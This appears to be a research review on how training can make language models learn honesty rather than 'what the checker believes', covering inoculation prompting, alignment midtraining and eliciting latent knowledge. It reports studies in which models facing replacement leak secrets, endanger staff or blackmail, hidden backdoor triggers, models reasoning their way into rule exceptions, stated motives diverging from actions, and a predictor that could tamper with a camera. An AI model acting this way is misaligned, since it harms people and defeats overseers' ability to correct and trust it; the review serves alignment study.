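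An edit can change more than the editor intended. For example, a language model that rewrites an answer to make it more accurate may also make it longer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this problem in reward models, which score answers so that developers can train a language model on the scores. It adds pairs labeled "tie", for instance by attaching two answers to a question that neither addresses. Differences between the two answers should then have no effect on the score. In *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), 100 selected ties raised accuracy from 71.0 to 80.2 percent on tests where the misleading features carried no information, and a different scheme needed 300 ties to do as well. With all the available ties, accuracy on data like the training set fell from 86.0 to 84.2 percent, because the model stopped using clues that still worked there.

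Pairs of examples edited to differ only in honesty can help rule out some of the other concepts a model might learn instead. According to the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), detectors trained to recognise deception inside a model may instead respond to features that accompany it, such as villainous characters, high-stakes vocabulary or negative sentiment. Two stories with the same villain and the same stakes, where he lies in only one of them, would separate deception from those features of the story.

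Editing a true statement into a false one, however carefully, does not separate honesty from the checker's beliefs, because a checker who knows the facts will also stop believing the statement. To separate them, the editor would have to change the facts behind the statement while keeping the statement and the checker's evidence the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses edits of a similar form, asking a language model to change the premise of an inference minimally and keep the conclusion word for word. But an editor would think to hold the checker's evidence fixed only after recognizing that the model might learn the checker's beliefs instead of honesty.

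### Labelling the cases where models disagree

Labels are more useful on examples where the candidate concepts imply different answers. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method that makes a network find such examples. The paper illustrates the problem with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which a model can sort by animal or by background. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which one is intended.

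Their network has a shared body and two output layers, called heads. Both heads learn to predict the labels of the training photographs. They also make predictions for a set of unlabelled photographs that includes the unusual combinations, and a penalty pushes the two sets of predictions towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's prediction does not help predict the other's. Penalising agreement alone would not be enough, because the second head could then predict the opposite of the first while using the same feature. People label the 16 photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that got more of them right.

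In one test, every waterbird in the training photographs had water behind it and every landbird had land. The chosen head scored 82.4 percent on the combination of bird and background where it was least accurate, compared with 34.8 percent for two networks trained independently. With four labels, the method beat two ways of fine-tuning on 128 labels. On a simpler task, a single label was enough. The method did less well on photographs of faces, scoring 55.0 percent on the hardest group, compared with 81.1 percent for an earlier method. But the earlier method's settings were tuned using labels for every group, and without those labels it scored 40.6 percent.

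The results depend heavily on which unlabelled photographs are used. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied the share of unlabelled cases on which the intended concept and its rival agree. Lee and colleagues' method did best when this share was one half, while a related method that penalises agreement directly did best when it was zero. A method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the share moved away from its best value. Developers can't measure the share directly without the labels they are trying to avoid collecting.

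Benoit and colleagues also found that switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered performance by up to 20 points, and that using more than two candidate rules brought no meaningful improvement. Many rules are independent of the first head's rule, and the network's inductive bias determines which of them the second head learns. If neither head learns the intended concept, later labelling cannot fix this. Developers would notice the problem because both heads would do badly on the labelled cases.

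The mathematician Stuart Armstrong calls the wider problem concept extrapolation: extending a concept from the narrow situations where a model learned it to new ones. His series of posts, *Concept Extrapolation*, starts from the premise that training data is always insufficient. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses pairs of digits to show how unlabelled data can narrow the choice of rule. Each training image shows a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two possible rules, one for each digit, but a rule could also rely on any curve of either digit. Once a model sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If it saw images that mixed the left and right halves of digits, the candidates would be different.

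Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied this to the coin game. Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward there, and an algorithm produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right. The agent could aim for the average of the two, or a person could choose between two images, one typical of each goal. The researchers tested four agents on 50,000 levels:

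| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random heights | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of the two candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Candidate goal chosen by a person | 71.7% |

One yes-or-no answer from a person added about six points. But the agent still missed the coin on 28 percent of levels. The researchers didn't compare it with an agent trained on randomly placed coins, so it is hard to judge how good 71.7 percent is. Armstrong's company has also kept the algorithm proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the decisive step.

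In the interview, Armstrong gives a harder case, in which someone rewards an AI for videos of happy people. The goal "produce such videos" will always fit the training data at least as well as "make people happy". A person can pick the intended goal only if the algorithm proposes it as a candidate. Armstrong strongly believes that making real people happy would be one of the next simplest candidates for a model that understands the world, but he says he has not proved it.

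Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*, note that people often haven't worked out the boundaries of their own concept. In their example, a user wants to teach a sentiment classifier that a religion is neutral, as in "I'm Muslim". The model may learn that every sentence about religion is neutral and then get "I love Islam" wrong. Their method, CoAlign, trains a small local model on this concept alone and a global model on everything. A language model writes new sentences, favouring ones on which the two models disagree. The user labels them, and each label is used to correct whichever model was wrong. This repeats until no new disagreements turn up.

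In their small example, the answer is a weighted sum of three features, and each model uses the smallest weights that fit its data. The user's concept covers only cases whose first two features are equal.

| | Weights |
|---|---|
| Local model, after one example of the concept: (1, 1, 0) gives 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Global model, after that example and an older one: (0, 1, 1) gives 2 | (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) |
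| Global model, after the user adds that (0, 0, 1) gives 0 | (0, 2, 0) |

The case (0, 0, 1) reveals the conflict because the local model outputs 0 and the global model outputs 2/3. After the user labels this case, the two models agree on every case the concept covers, although their weights still differ.

In a pilot study, CoAlign helped users clarify what they meant, which makes it attractive for a concept like honesty. A user needs only a few starting examples and the ability to recognise the right answer. Its weakness is what Khani and Ribeiro call false agreement, where both models make the same mistake. CoAlign therefore also has the user label some cases on which the models agree, though less often as labelling goes on. If both models have learned to output what the checker believes, they agree on nearly everything and the process ends with the wrong concept. Labelling more cases doesn't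 help if the user is the checker.

### A wider range of situations

Developers who can't tell which examples are disambiguating can widen the range of examples and hope to include some. The online essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network learning to recognise forks. If the training forks have three to five tines, a six-tined fork differs in a feature relevant to what a fork is. Lighting and viewing angle are irrelevant to that, but varying them still helps because it stops the network from relying on them. The essay cites work on flying robots in which widely varying the wall colours, lighting and furniture in a simulator greatly improved performance in real rooms.

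Varying the training data along the wrong dimension helps little, as the varied layouts of the coin game showed. Honesty examples on a thousand subjects and in every tone would help to rule out "avoid villainous vocabulary", but not "say what the checker will believe". A developer who doesn't know which dimension matters has to vary many of them and pay for labels on all the cases. To check whether the variation worked, the developer can leave one kind of case out of training, such as forks with four tines, and test the model on it.

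For language models, the essay recommends adding a small share of generated scenarios about high-stakes decisions to the training data. In one, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy its own weights out of the developer's control. In another, the model realises that it could steer the people around it towards a world they would like better. Ordinary chatbot training doesn't cover such situations. Someone has to decide the right answer to each scenario beforehand, which is hardest for the edge cases the scenarios are meant to cover.

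The essay also warns that such training could backfire. If most of a model's training rewards it for seeking power and a few late examples teach it to conclude "I am a helpful assistant", a model that reasons well may decide the examples were mistaken. The essay includes no experiments of its own on this, and its author says little existing work applies broadening directly to alignment.

### Accounting for the unwanted trait

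All these methods change which examples the model sees. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, instead kept the same examples and added an instruction before each one. They first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. The model learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated questions. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out at test time, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. With "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

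The method also works on part of a dataset. A model fine-tuned on an equal mix of Spanish and French answers used Spanish about 60 percent of the time and French about 40 percent. When the fine-tuning data had the Spanish instruction in front of the Spanish answers only, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait easier for the model to predict. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. If the prompt asks for Spanish, the model already predicts Spanish, so training changes its use of Spanish little but still teaches it to use capitals. In an experiment that supports this, the researchers taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that an invented character called "Alice" answers in capitals and another called "Bob" answers in Spanish. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after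 the model had learned it.

They then studied emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour. Putting the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example almost completely prevented the broad behaviour for three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. One of the datasets contained only odd but harmless tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The wording matters a good deal, since a prompt about code with subtle errors also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention the errors had no effect.

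Tan and colleagues also mixed 6,000 insecure programs, each with a secret trigger in the request, with 6,000 secure ones. They stopped the trigger from causing misaligned answers just by mentioning "an unusual token" in the prompt, without needing to know what the trigger was or which examples contained it.

Inoculation needs no extra labels or examples, but someone has to recognise the unwanted trait and describe it. It can also weaken the wanted trait. The Spanish instruction made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, but it did not have this effect on the Qwen model.

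The more serious side effect is that prompts can still bring out the trait. Tan and colleagues found that several prompts still produced broad misalignment after inoculation, including "You write insecure code", which they had never used in training and which doesn't ask for malice. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured the problem in a variant of the method that first trains the model on documents about an invented word. Misalignment on familiar kinds of questions was 0.21 under the ordinary test prompt and 0.51 when the model was told it was in a quarantine environment. Negating the training prompt often brought out the bad behaviour too, so the model had partly learned to react to the word itself, regardless of the sentence's meaning.

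Testing with only the ordinary prompt would miss this. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) recommends testing with the original inoculation prompt, rephrased and negated versions of it, and unrelated prompts. It also recommends subtracting the model's score under the same prompt before fine-tuning, since a model told to be evil may behave badly even without fine-tuning. If a model fine-tuned on safe data shows the same reaction, inoculation did not cause it.

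*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes two ways to restrict the leftover trait. The first mixes in some clean answers under the inoculation prompt, which weakens the trait considerably, though a substantial amount remains. The second adds a password, so the trait appears much less often unless the prompt and the password are both present. A developer could then block the password when the model is in use.

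A developer might try inoculation for honesty by putting "You say whatever the person checking will believe" in front of honesty examples. The Spanish experiment is encouraging in one way, because the prompt determined whether the model kept Spanish or capitals even though the two occurred together in every training example. But Spanish and capitals are separately visible in each answer, whereas a true answer that the checker believes is a single behaviour with two possible explanations. Insecure code is a closer comparison, because there too one behaviour fits two concepts, and the prompt made the model learn the narrow one. Even after inoculation, developers would need to test the model on questions the checker gets wrong to find out which concept it had learned.

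## Training on explanations before examples

An inoculation prompt is only about a sentence long. Developers can also explain the intended concept earlier and at far greater length by training the model on documents about it before showing it any examples, a method called alignment midtraining. This is attractive for teaching honesty because a document can describe what an honest speaker does when the person checking is mistaken. The writer of a story decides what is true in it, so the story can include such a mistake without anyone having to find a real one.

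### The procedure

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, describe a version with four steps:

1. Write a specification that sets out how the model should behave and why.
2. Have a language model generate a large and varied set of documents that discuss the specification.
3. Train the model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining.
4. Fine-tune it on examples of the wanted behaviour.

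The second step takes the most work. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) combined 36 subject areas with 68 kinds of document, such as newspaper articles, meeting minutes and incident reports. A language model wrote each document, criticised it and rewrote it. A second model then checked, among other things, that the document stated the rule correctly and read like a real text. About a fifth failed, and the researchers mixed the rest with an equal amount of general text.

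The format of the explanations also matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with documents about the constitution in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They turned these documents into chats between a user and the assistant, and trained separate models on each format. The models trained on the documents learned the facts better. The researchers suggest that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from ordinary text, whereas the chats may only teach it that the assistant makes things up on this subject.

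Documents may also teach a concept poorly when they say what it is not. Baines and colleagues cite research by Mayne and colleagues on "negation neglect", in which models fail to learn the negations in their training text. Their own documents about one rule never deliberately mention the other in order to deny it. An honesty specification would naturally warn that honesty does not mean saying what the checker will believe. If the model misses the "not", the warning could strengthen the association between the two instead of weakening it.

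### One set of cheeses, two values

Li and colleagues tested whether documents can determine which concept a model learns when several fit the same examples. Their examples were chats in which an assistant states its tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These tastes could reflect a preference for what is affordable, a preference for what is American, or just a liking for certain cheeses.

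The researchers wrote one specification that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and another that explained them by love of America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. Because the chats were the same, the difference must come from the documents. Models trained on the documents but not the chats showed the values less strongly.

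That last comparison matters because documents full of praise for America might make a model more pro-American whatever it learns afterwards. They steer the fine-tuning only if the documents and the examples together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Baines and colleagues put this as a formula, where *T* is the strength of the value in the finished model:

interaction = *T*(both) − *T*(examples only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither)

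Suppose a model scores 30 without the examples or the documents, 40 with only the examples, and 50 with only the documents. If it scores 60 with both, the effects add up and the interaction is zero. A score of 75 would give an interaction of 15.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six small models with both values, which gave 12 interactions. Six were clearly positive, one was barely positive and five were indistinguishable from zero. On Llama, the model used in the original experiment, the interaction was 0.16 for America but −0.04 for affordability. In three of the six models, the American documents had a stronger effect without the cheese chats than with them. The replication was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable, and it used one training seed per case where Li and colleagues had used four. Even so, documents seem to only sometimes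 influence what small models learn from ambiguous examples.

### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In their test, a language model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user and included no email or threat of replacement.

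The specification addressed the motives behind such behaviour. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often, in percent, the models did something harmful.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
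|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68 | 54 |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then examples | 5 | 7 |

Neither documents alone nor examples alone came close to the result in the last row. Baines and colleagues tested the published models themselves and measured 3.3 and 10.7 percent, so the result doesn't depend on who measures it.

Training on the documents also reduced the number of examples needed. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to behave equally well. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the examples contained no written-out reasoning and 10 times fewer if they did. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions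 even without the documents, and the documents no longer gave an advantage. Each point in this comparison comes from a single training run, and the comparison doesn't count the resources the documents required.

### Rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, one explained the values behind each rule, and one divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were about equally long, and all three used the same amount of training text. Both longer versions led to less harmful behaviour than the rules alone.

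Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule so that it seemed to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, explaining the values reduced this from 20 to 2 percent, while adding subrules reduced it only to 12 percent. The figures for Qwen3 were 6 percent with bare rules, 0 with explanations and 2 with subrules. Explanations presumably help because they limit what a rule can plausibly mean. For example, "Do not deceive the user" could be read as allowing a true but misleading statement, but that reading is less plausible when the model is also told that users rely on the answer to make decisions.

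Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning examples. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases much like their test, with the assistant passing up an unethical shortcut in each, but harmful behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on answers in which the assistant also discussed its values reduced the rate to about 3 percent in the best version. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, although in these the user faced a dilemma and the assistant only gave advice.

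It is hard to tell how much of this came from the reasons, because the answers also improved in other ways. In the last step of preparing the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19 percent.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that giving reasons for rules made little difference to how models did in later tests of misalignment and honesty. They trained models on three constitutions that shared five rules, one of which was to be honest. The first constitution gave no reasons, the second said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other four rules from a duty to support America.

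The two results may conflict less than they seem to. In the third constitution, the reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust in American AI. A model could accept this reason without getting better at judging whether a particular act is harmful. The explanations that worked for Li and colleagues were about the temptations the model would face in the test. Khursheed and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward all their models for following the rules, which may have evened out differences caused by the documents.

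### Profit or the Charter

Baines and colleagues wanted to know how much contrary evidence it would take to overcome the effect of documents. They invented a world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk may be trying to pay as little as possible, a motive the researchers call Coin, or it may be following the Charter, a set of rules that don't involve price. Under the Charter, the clerk first excludes any crew that lacks the skill or specialty a voyage requires, or that has already made three runs that week. It then chooses the remaining crew with the fewest runs this year. It breaks ties by the longest wait since the last run, then by the most deferrals this quarter, and finally by registry rank.

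In one training example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Of the five crews available, only Kest has a skill rating of at least 4. Kest charges 40 coins to mobilise, 20 coins per sailor per day and 65 coins for a specialty, a total of 405. The next cheapest crew costs 510. Both motives select Kest, so the example is ambiguous. If Kest charged another 110 coins, Coin would select the other crew and the example would be disambiguating.

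The researchers trained models on documents about Coin, documents about the Charter, or unrelated text. The documents about each motive totalled 190 million tokens, including the general text mixed in. After general chat training, each model learned from 8,192 assignments. In one condition, all were ambiguous. In two others, 164 (2 percent) were disambiguating examples that favoured one motive. The table shows the percentage of new cases with conflicting motives in which the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the Charter.

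| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favour Coin | 164 examples favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the Charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| Unrelated | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| About Coin | 5 | 0 | 38 |

The first column shows midtraining succeeding, more clearly than in the cheese experiment. The same ambiguous examples led to Charter choices 90 percent of the time after one set of documents and 5 percent of the time after the other. But 164 examples favouring Coin then cut the 90 percent to 13 percent, only eight points more than for a model trained on no text about the Charter. Increasing the training text to a billion tokens raised the figure only to 17 percent. Two smaller models followed the same pattern, but the documents had no effect on the smallest, which had 4 billion weights.

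Baines and colleagues say that the preference reverses in both directions, but their own figures don't quite support this. After training on Coin documents and then 164 Charter examples, GLM-4.5-Air still chose Coin more often than the Charter, by 46 to 38 percent. The Coin documents, which are about profit, partly offset the Charter examples. Baines and colleagues acknowledge this case as the one exception.

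The middle row shows that disambiguating examples, when developers can find them, can help even without documents about the Charter. Training on 164 examples that favoured the Charter raised the model's Charter choices from 37 to 77 percent. In a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the same examples led to 85 percent Charter choices, compared with 75 percent from 190 million tokens of documents.

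If the labels are right, a model that switches to Coin despite the documents is responding correctly to its evidence, so a developer may not want the documents to outweigh the 164 Coin examples. Coin fits all 8,192 training examples, while the Charter fits only 8,028. A learner could keep the Charter by treating the other 164 as exceptions, but recording which of the 8,192 they were would take about 1,150 bits.

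When the model is being taught honesty, these labels are likely to be wrong because a mistaken checker produced them. If 2 percent of the training labels are wrong in this way, the model is in the same position as the Charter model after the 164 Coin examples, and 190 million tokens of explanation did little to help that model.

In the email test, the documents protect better against contrary examples, though the protection fades as those examples accumulate. Baines and colleagues replaced some of Li and colleagues' fine-tuning examples with answers that broke the specification. With 2 percent of the examples replaced, Qwen2.5 models trained on the documents behaved harmfully 31 percent of the time, up from 6 percent, while models not trained on them reached 65 percent. With 20 percent replaced, the models trained on the documents were also as harmful as before any of this training. Qwen3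 returned to its original level of harmful behavior only when 80 percent of the examples were bad.

### Rules that no example shows

Documents are also supposed to help in cases the examples don't cover. Seven clauses of the Charter can decide which crew gets a voyage. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the Charter, but two of these clauses, the limit of three runs a week and the tie-break by deferrals, never affected the decision. The examples therefore fitted both the full Charter and a version without those two clauses.

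All the models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without training on documents about the Charter. The documents helped on cases that depended on one of the other two clauses. GLM-4.5-Air made the Charter's choice in 53 percent of these cases with the documents and 19 percent without them. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did so in 37 percent with the documents and 26 percent without them, so even with the documents it usually didn't make the Charter's choice.

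About half of the documents worked through a concrete case, such as four crews with equal records and different numbers of deferrals. Baines and colleagues suspected that these cases produced much of the gain. When they replaced the worked cases for the two missing clauses with the same amount of general description, the gain shrank in both models. In a separate experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, they removed the worked cases for every clause and fine-tuned on ambiguous examples. Charter choices rose from 22 to 37 percent with descriptions alone, compared with 65 percent with the full set of documents.

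Some of what looks like learning from explanations is therefore learning from examples contained in documents. This is relevant to whether a bias must be concrete to be useful. It also gives writers of an honesty specification a reason to include many stories in which the checker is wrong and the assistant says so.

A second invented subject gave a worse result. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and functions can't return values. The fine-tuning examples used four of its rules but never required four others, such as writing AND in capitals. The researchers then tested the models on problems that each required one rule. The table shows how often, in percent, the models used the four rules missing from the examples.

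| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 billion weights | 47.7 | 25.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemma, 31 billion weights | 59.6 | 59.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion weights | 74.6 | 67.8 | 49.6 |

Fine-tuning made the models forget or stop applying rules that the examples never contradicted, which surprised Baines and colleagues. This may have happened because a thousand programs without a capital AND are weak evidence that Python 4 doesn't have one, since a representative sample would have included programs that used it. The researchers had filtered those programs out, but nothing in the training data showed this. Similarly, if an assistant never contradicts its checker in thousands of honesty examples, a model may learn that assistants never contradict their checkers.

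### What a model says about its motives

The 164 Coin examples changed the Charter model's assignments but hardly changed its answers in chat. Baines and colleagues questioned the model before and after this training. Both versions recalled the clauses equally well, recited them when asked how they would choose a crew, and gave answers that put rules before profit about equally often. One question, for example, described a supplier who was owed the next order under a fairness policy and another who was cheaper this time. A developer who relied on such questions would have rated the two versions the same, although one followed the Charter in 90 percent of the disputed assignments and the other in 13 percent.

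As the Charter's crew became more expensive, the model fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples kept choosing it, while the model that had seen 164 Coin examples chose it less and less often.

The gap also appears in a model's written reasoning. After reinforcement learning on the same task, a Gemma model often worked through the Charter's criteria, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have seen in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

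Khursheed and colleagues found a related effect when they rewarded models for breaking a rule against causing harm. Models that had learned a constitution usually used their knowledge of the rules to find an exception. Reasoning that the rules did not cover the case preceded 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the same model without this training.

Training on documents may simply affect a model's ability to talk about the Charter, and training on decisions its ability to assign crews, so these results don't show that the models were hiding a motive. Kutasov and colleagues name the risk that a model memorises its constitution without internalising it. A model's sincere-sounding account of why honesty matters is therefore poor evidence that it will contradict a mistaken checker.

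### What later training leaves

Developers usually follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the ambiguous crew assignments instead of training on worked answers. When the models answered without reasoning first, those with and without Charter documents ended up only 8 percentage points apart, and both mostly chose Coin. When they reasoned first, the documents gave a moderate advantage, which reinforcement learning then slightly reduced. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model already tries successfully, and finding the lowest price may be easier than applying the Charter clause by clause. In the Python 4 setting, reinforcement learning helped more with the rules missing from the examples. Their use rose to about 20 percent and stopped there, while use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70 percent.

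OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports largely negative results from a test of three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well, another on the same number about fictional AIs that behaved badly, and the third on neither set. It then trained all three extensively in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

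On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On most tests of ordinary chat, the models trained on either set of documents behaved similarly, and both often did better than the model trained on neither. On agentic tests, all three models averaged about the same. In some tests, the model that had read about bad AIs behaved best. OpenAI has no firm explanation but suggests that either kind of document may make failures more noticeable to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster afterwards.

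Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage of training on documents over training on example answers can disappear with further fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 2,500 documents linking AI assistants with concern for animals, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, the first scored 77 percent and the second 40 percent. After fine-tuning on 2,500 unrelated examples, they scored 48 and 42 percent, and after 5,000, both scored about 52 percent.

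The initial comparison favors the documents because they gave the model 5.12 million tokens to learn from, while the questions and answers gave it 0.19 million. The models also tied at the end partly because the second one improved, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh attribute to format differences between the two sets of questions and answers. But the fall from 77 to about 50 is large for training on a few thousand examples unrelated to animals.

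The best evidence of lasting effects comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who trained Claude models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, though none of the stories was about blackmail. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on expectations about AIs that it learned in pretraining, many of them from science fiction, and that the stories change those expectations. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

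Later reinforcement learning can still undo the effects of this training. Khursheed and colleagues found that models learned to break their constitution when rewarded for it, with some delay for only one of the two kinds of violation tested. Even rewards meant to support honesty reduced it. On the factual questions of the honesty test MASK, their models lied less after reading the documents and seeing examples, but went back to lying almost as much as before when a language model judged their answers and rewarded those that followed the constitution. Part of the reason may be that such a judge can reward only what looks honest to it.

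### Why the studies disagree

The studies found that documents can determine which of two motives a model learns when the later examples favour neither. Their findings differ on how long this lasts, and much of the difference comes from the training that follows the documents. In the successful email experiment, every fine-tuning example fitted the specification. OpenAI gave its models no safety training after the documents, to study the documents on their own. Li and colleagues had found that documents alone do far less than documents followed by examples, so a weak result from OpenAI's setup was to be expected. Baines and colleagues put contrary examples into both settings, and the effect weakened in both. They also mention a study of constitutional midtraining by Cho and colleagues, which found benefits in several settings but smaller ones under active pressure or conflict.

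The kind of reinforcement learning probably matters as well. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the Claude models kept their improvement through training that also rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's models went through long training in mathematics and code, which did not reinforce what they had learned from the documents. The documents differed too. OpenAI's documents described what fictional AIs did in particular situations, and the company says it did not try specifications or demonstrations.

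Another difference is how familiar the concept was. Baines and colleagues chose an invented world so that nothing from pretraining would interfere, but this meant that the documents had to teach the Charter from scratch. The models that Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues used had already learned that blackmail is wrong. Results from within the invented world support this explanation. Without the worked cases, the Charter documents lost most of their effect, but the documents about Coin, which involve saving money, an idea found in any language model's training data, were hardly affected. Models trained on the Coin documents chose the cheapest crew 79 percent of the time without worked cases and 81 percent with them.

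Models have also already learned about honesty, which is a reason for optimism about teaching it through descriptions. But they have also learned about telling people what they want to hear, and documents that draw on what a model has already learned could strengthen either.

Two other explanations look weaker. One is that the examples of Li and colleagues included reasons, whereas those of Baines and colleagues showed only an assignment, with no motive. But when Baines and colleagues framed the answers in the language of the Charter, the 12-billion-weight model behaved much as before. That framing was a short phrase rather than an argument, so longer explanations might still help. The other is Brazilek and Tidmarsh's suggestion that the effect of documents lasts longer if the model is trained on them before it learns to chat. In the email experiment, however, the method worked well on models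 that could already chat.

The evidence on both sides is uneven in quality. The two most favourable studies share several authors, most of them at Anthropic, and both rely heavily on similar tests in which an AI could protect itself or its goals by doing harm. Baines and colleagues ran most of their conditions once, on three families of models, in a setting far simpler than anything a deployed model would face. They also say that their method may not be the best available and that leading companies probably have better unpublished ones.

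## When nobody can label the cases that matter

Outside invented stories, a mistaken checker usually doesn't know they are mistaken, and on some questions nobody else can tell either. Developers then can't get even one reliable disambiguating example. They may still know something about the structure of the intended concept, such as that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They can then try to make the learner prefer concepts with that structure.

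Researchers have mostly studied this problem with truth as the intended concept, so the model should report what is true, as far as it can tell. As with honesty, the model could instead learn to report what a human would believe. Truth is easier to define than honesty, since there is little to dispute about whether a diamond is in a room.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem with an imagined AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The AI then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video can look good because someone has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must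 somehow represent the tampering.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two reporters fit all of these cases. The direct translator translates the predictor's own information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

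AI assistants would let the labellers judge harder cases, but the rival concept would then become "what people with assistants would believe". Training may also teach the predictor things that would take far more computation to explain to anyone.

### Preferences that might favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues looked for a preference that would make training produce the direct translator even though both reporters fit the data. They rejected a proposal if they could describe even one possible predictor, however unlikely, for which it would favour the human simulator.

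*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* first considers penalising complexity. The human simulator has to contain a model of how a person understands the world, while the translator needs only rules for finding a few concepts in the predictor. But those rules get longer as the predictor gets larger and stranger. If it represents the world as atoms or fields, the rules for translating "the diamond is in the room" may be very long. The simulator's model of a person stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the penalty favours the simulator.

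A penalty on computation time is more likely to favor the translator. The simulator must carry out the human model's reasoning for every question, whereas the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The penalty fails if the training questions require only easy reasoning, because the simulator's computation time is then fixed, while the translator may have to consult many of the predictor's variables, of which there could be 10¹³. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a dataset of sufficiently hard questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

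They also tried to use the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can work out the final video, so a reporter that needs only the early steps is probably a translator. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter can therefore use fewer of the predictor's steps if it reports what people will believe instead of whether the diamond is safe.

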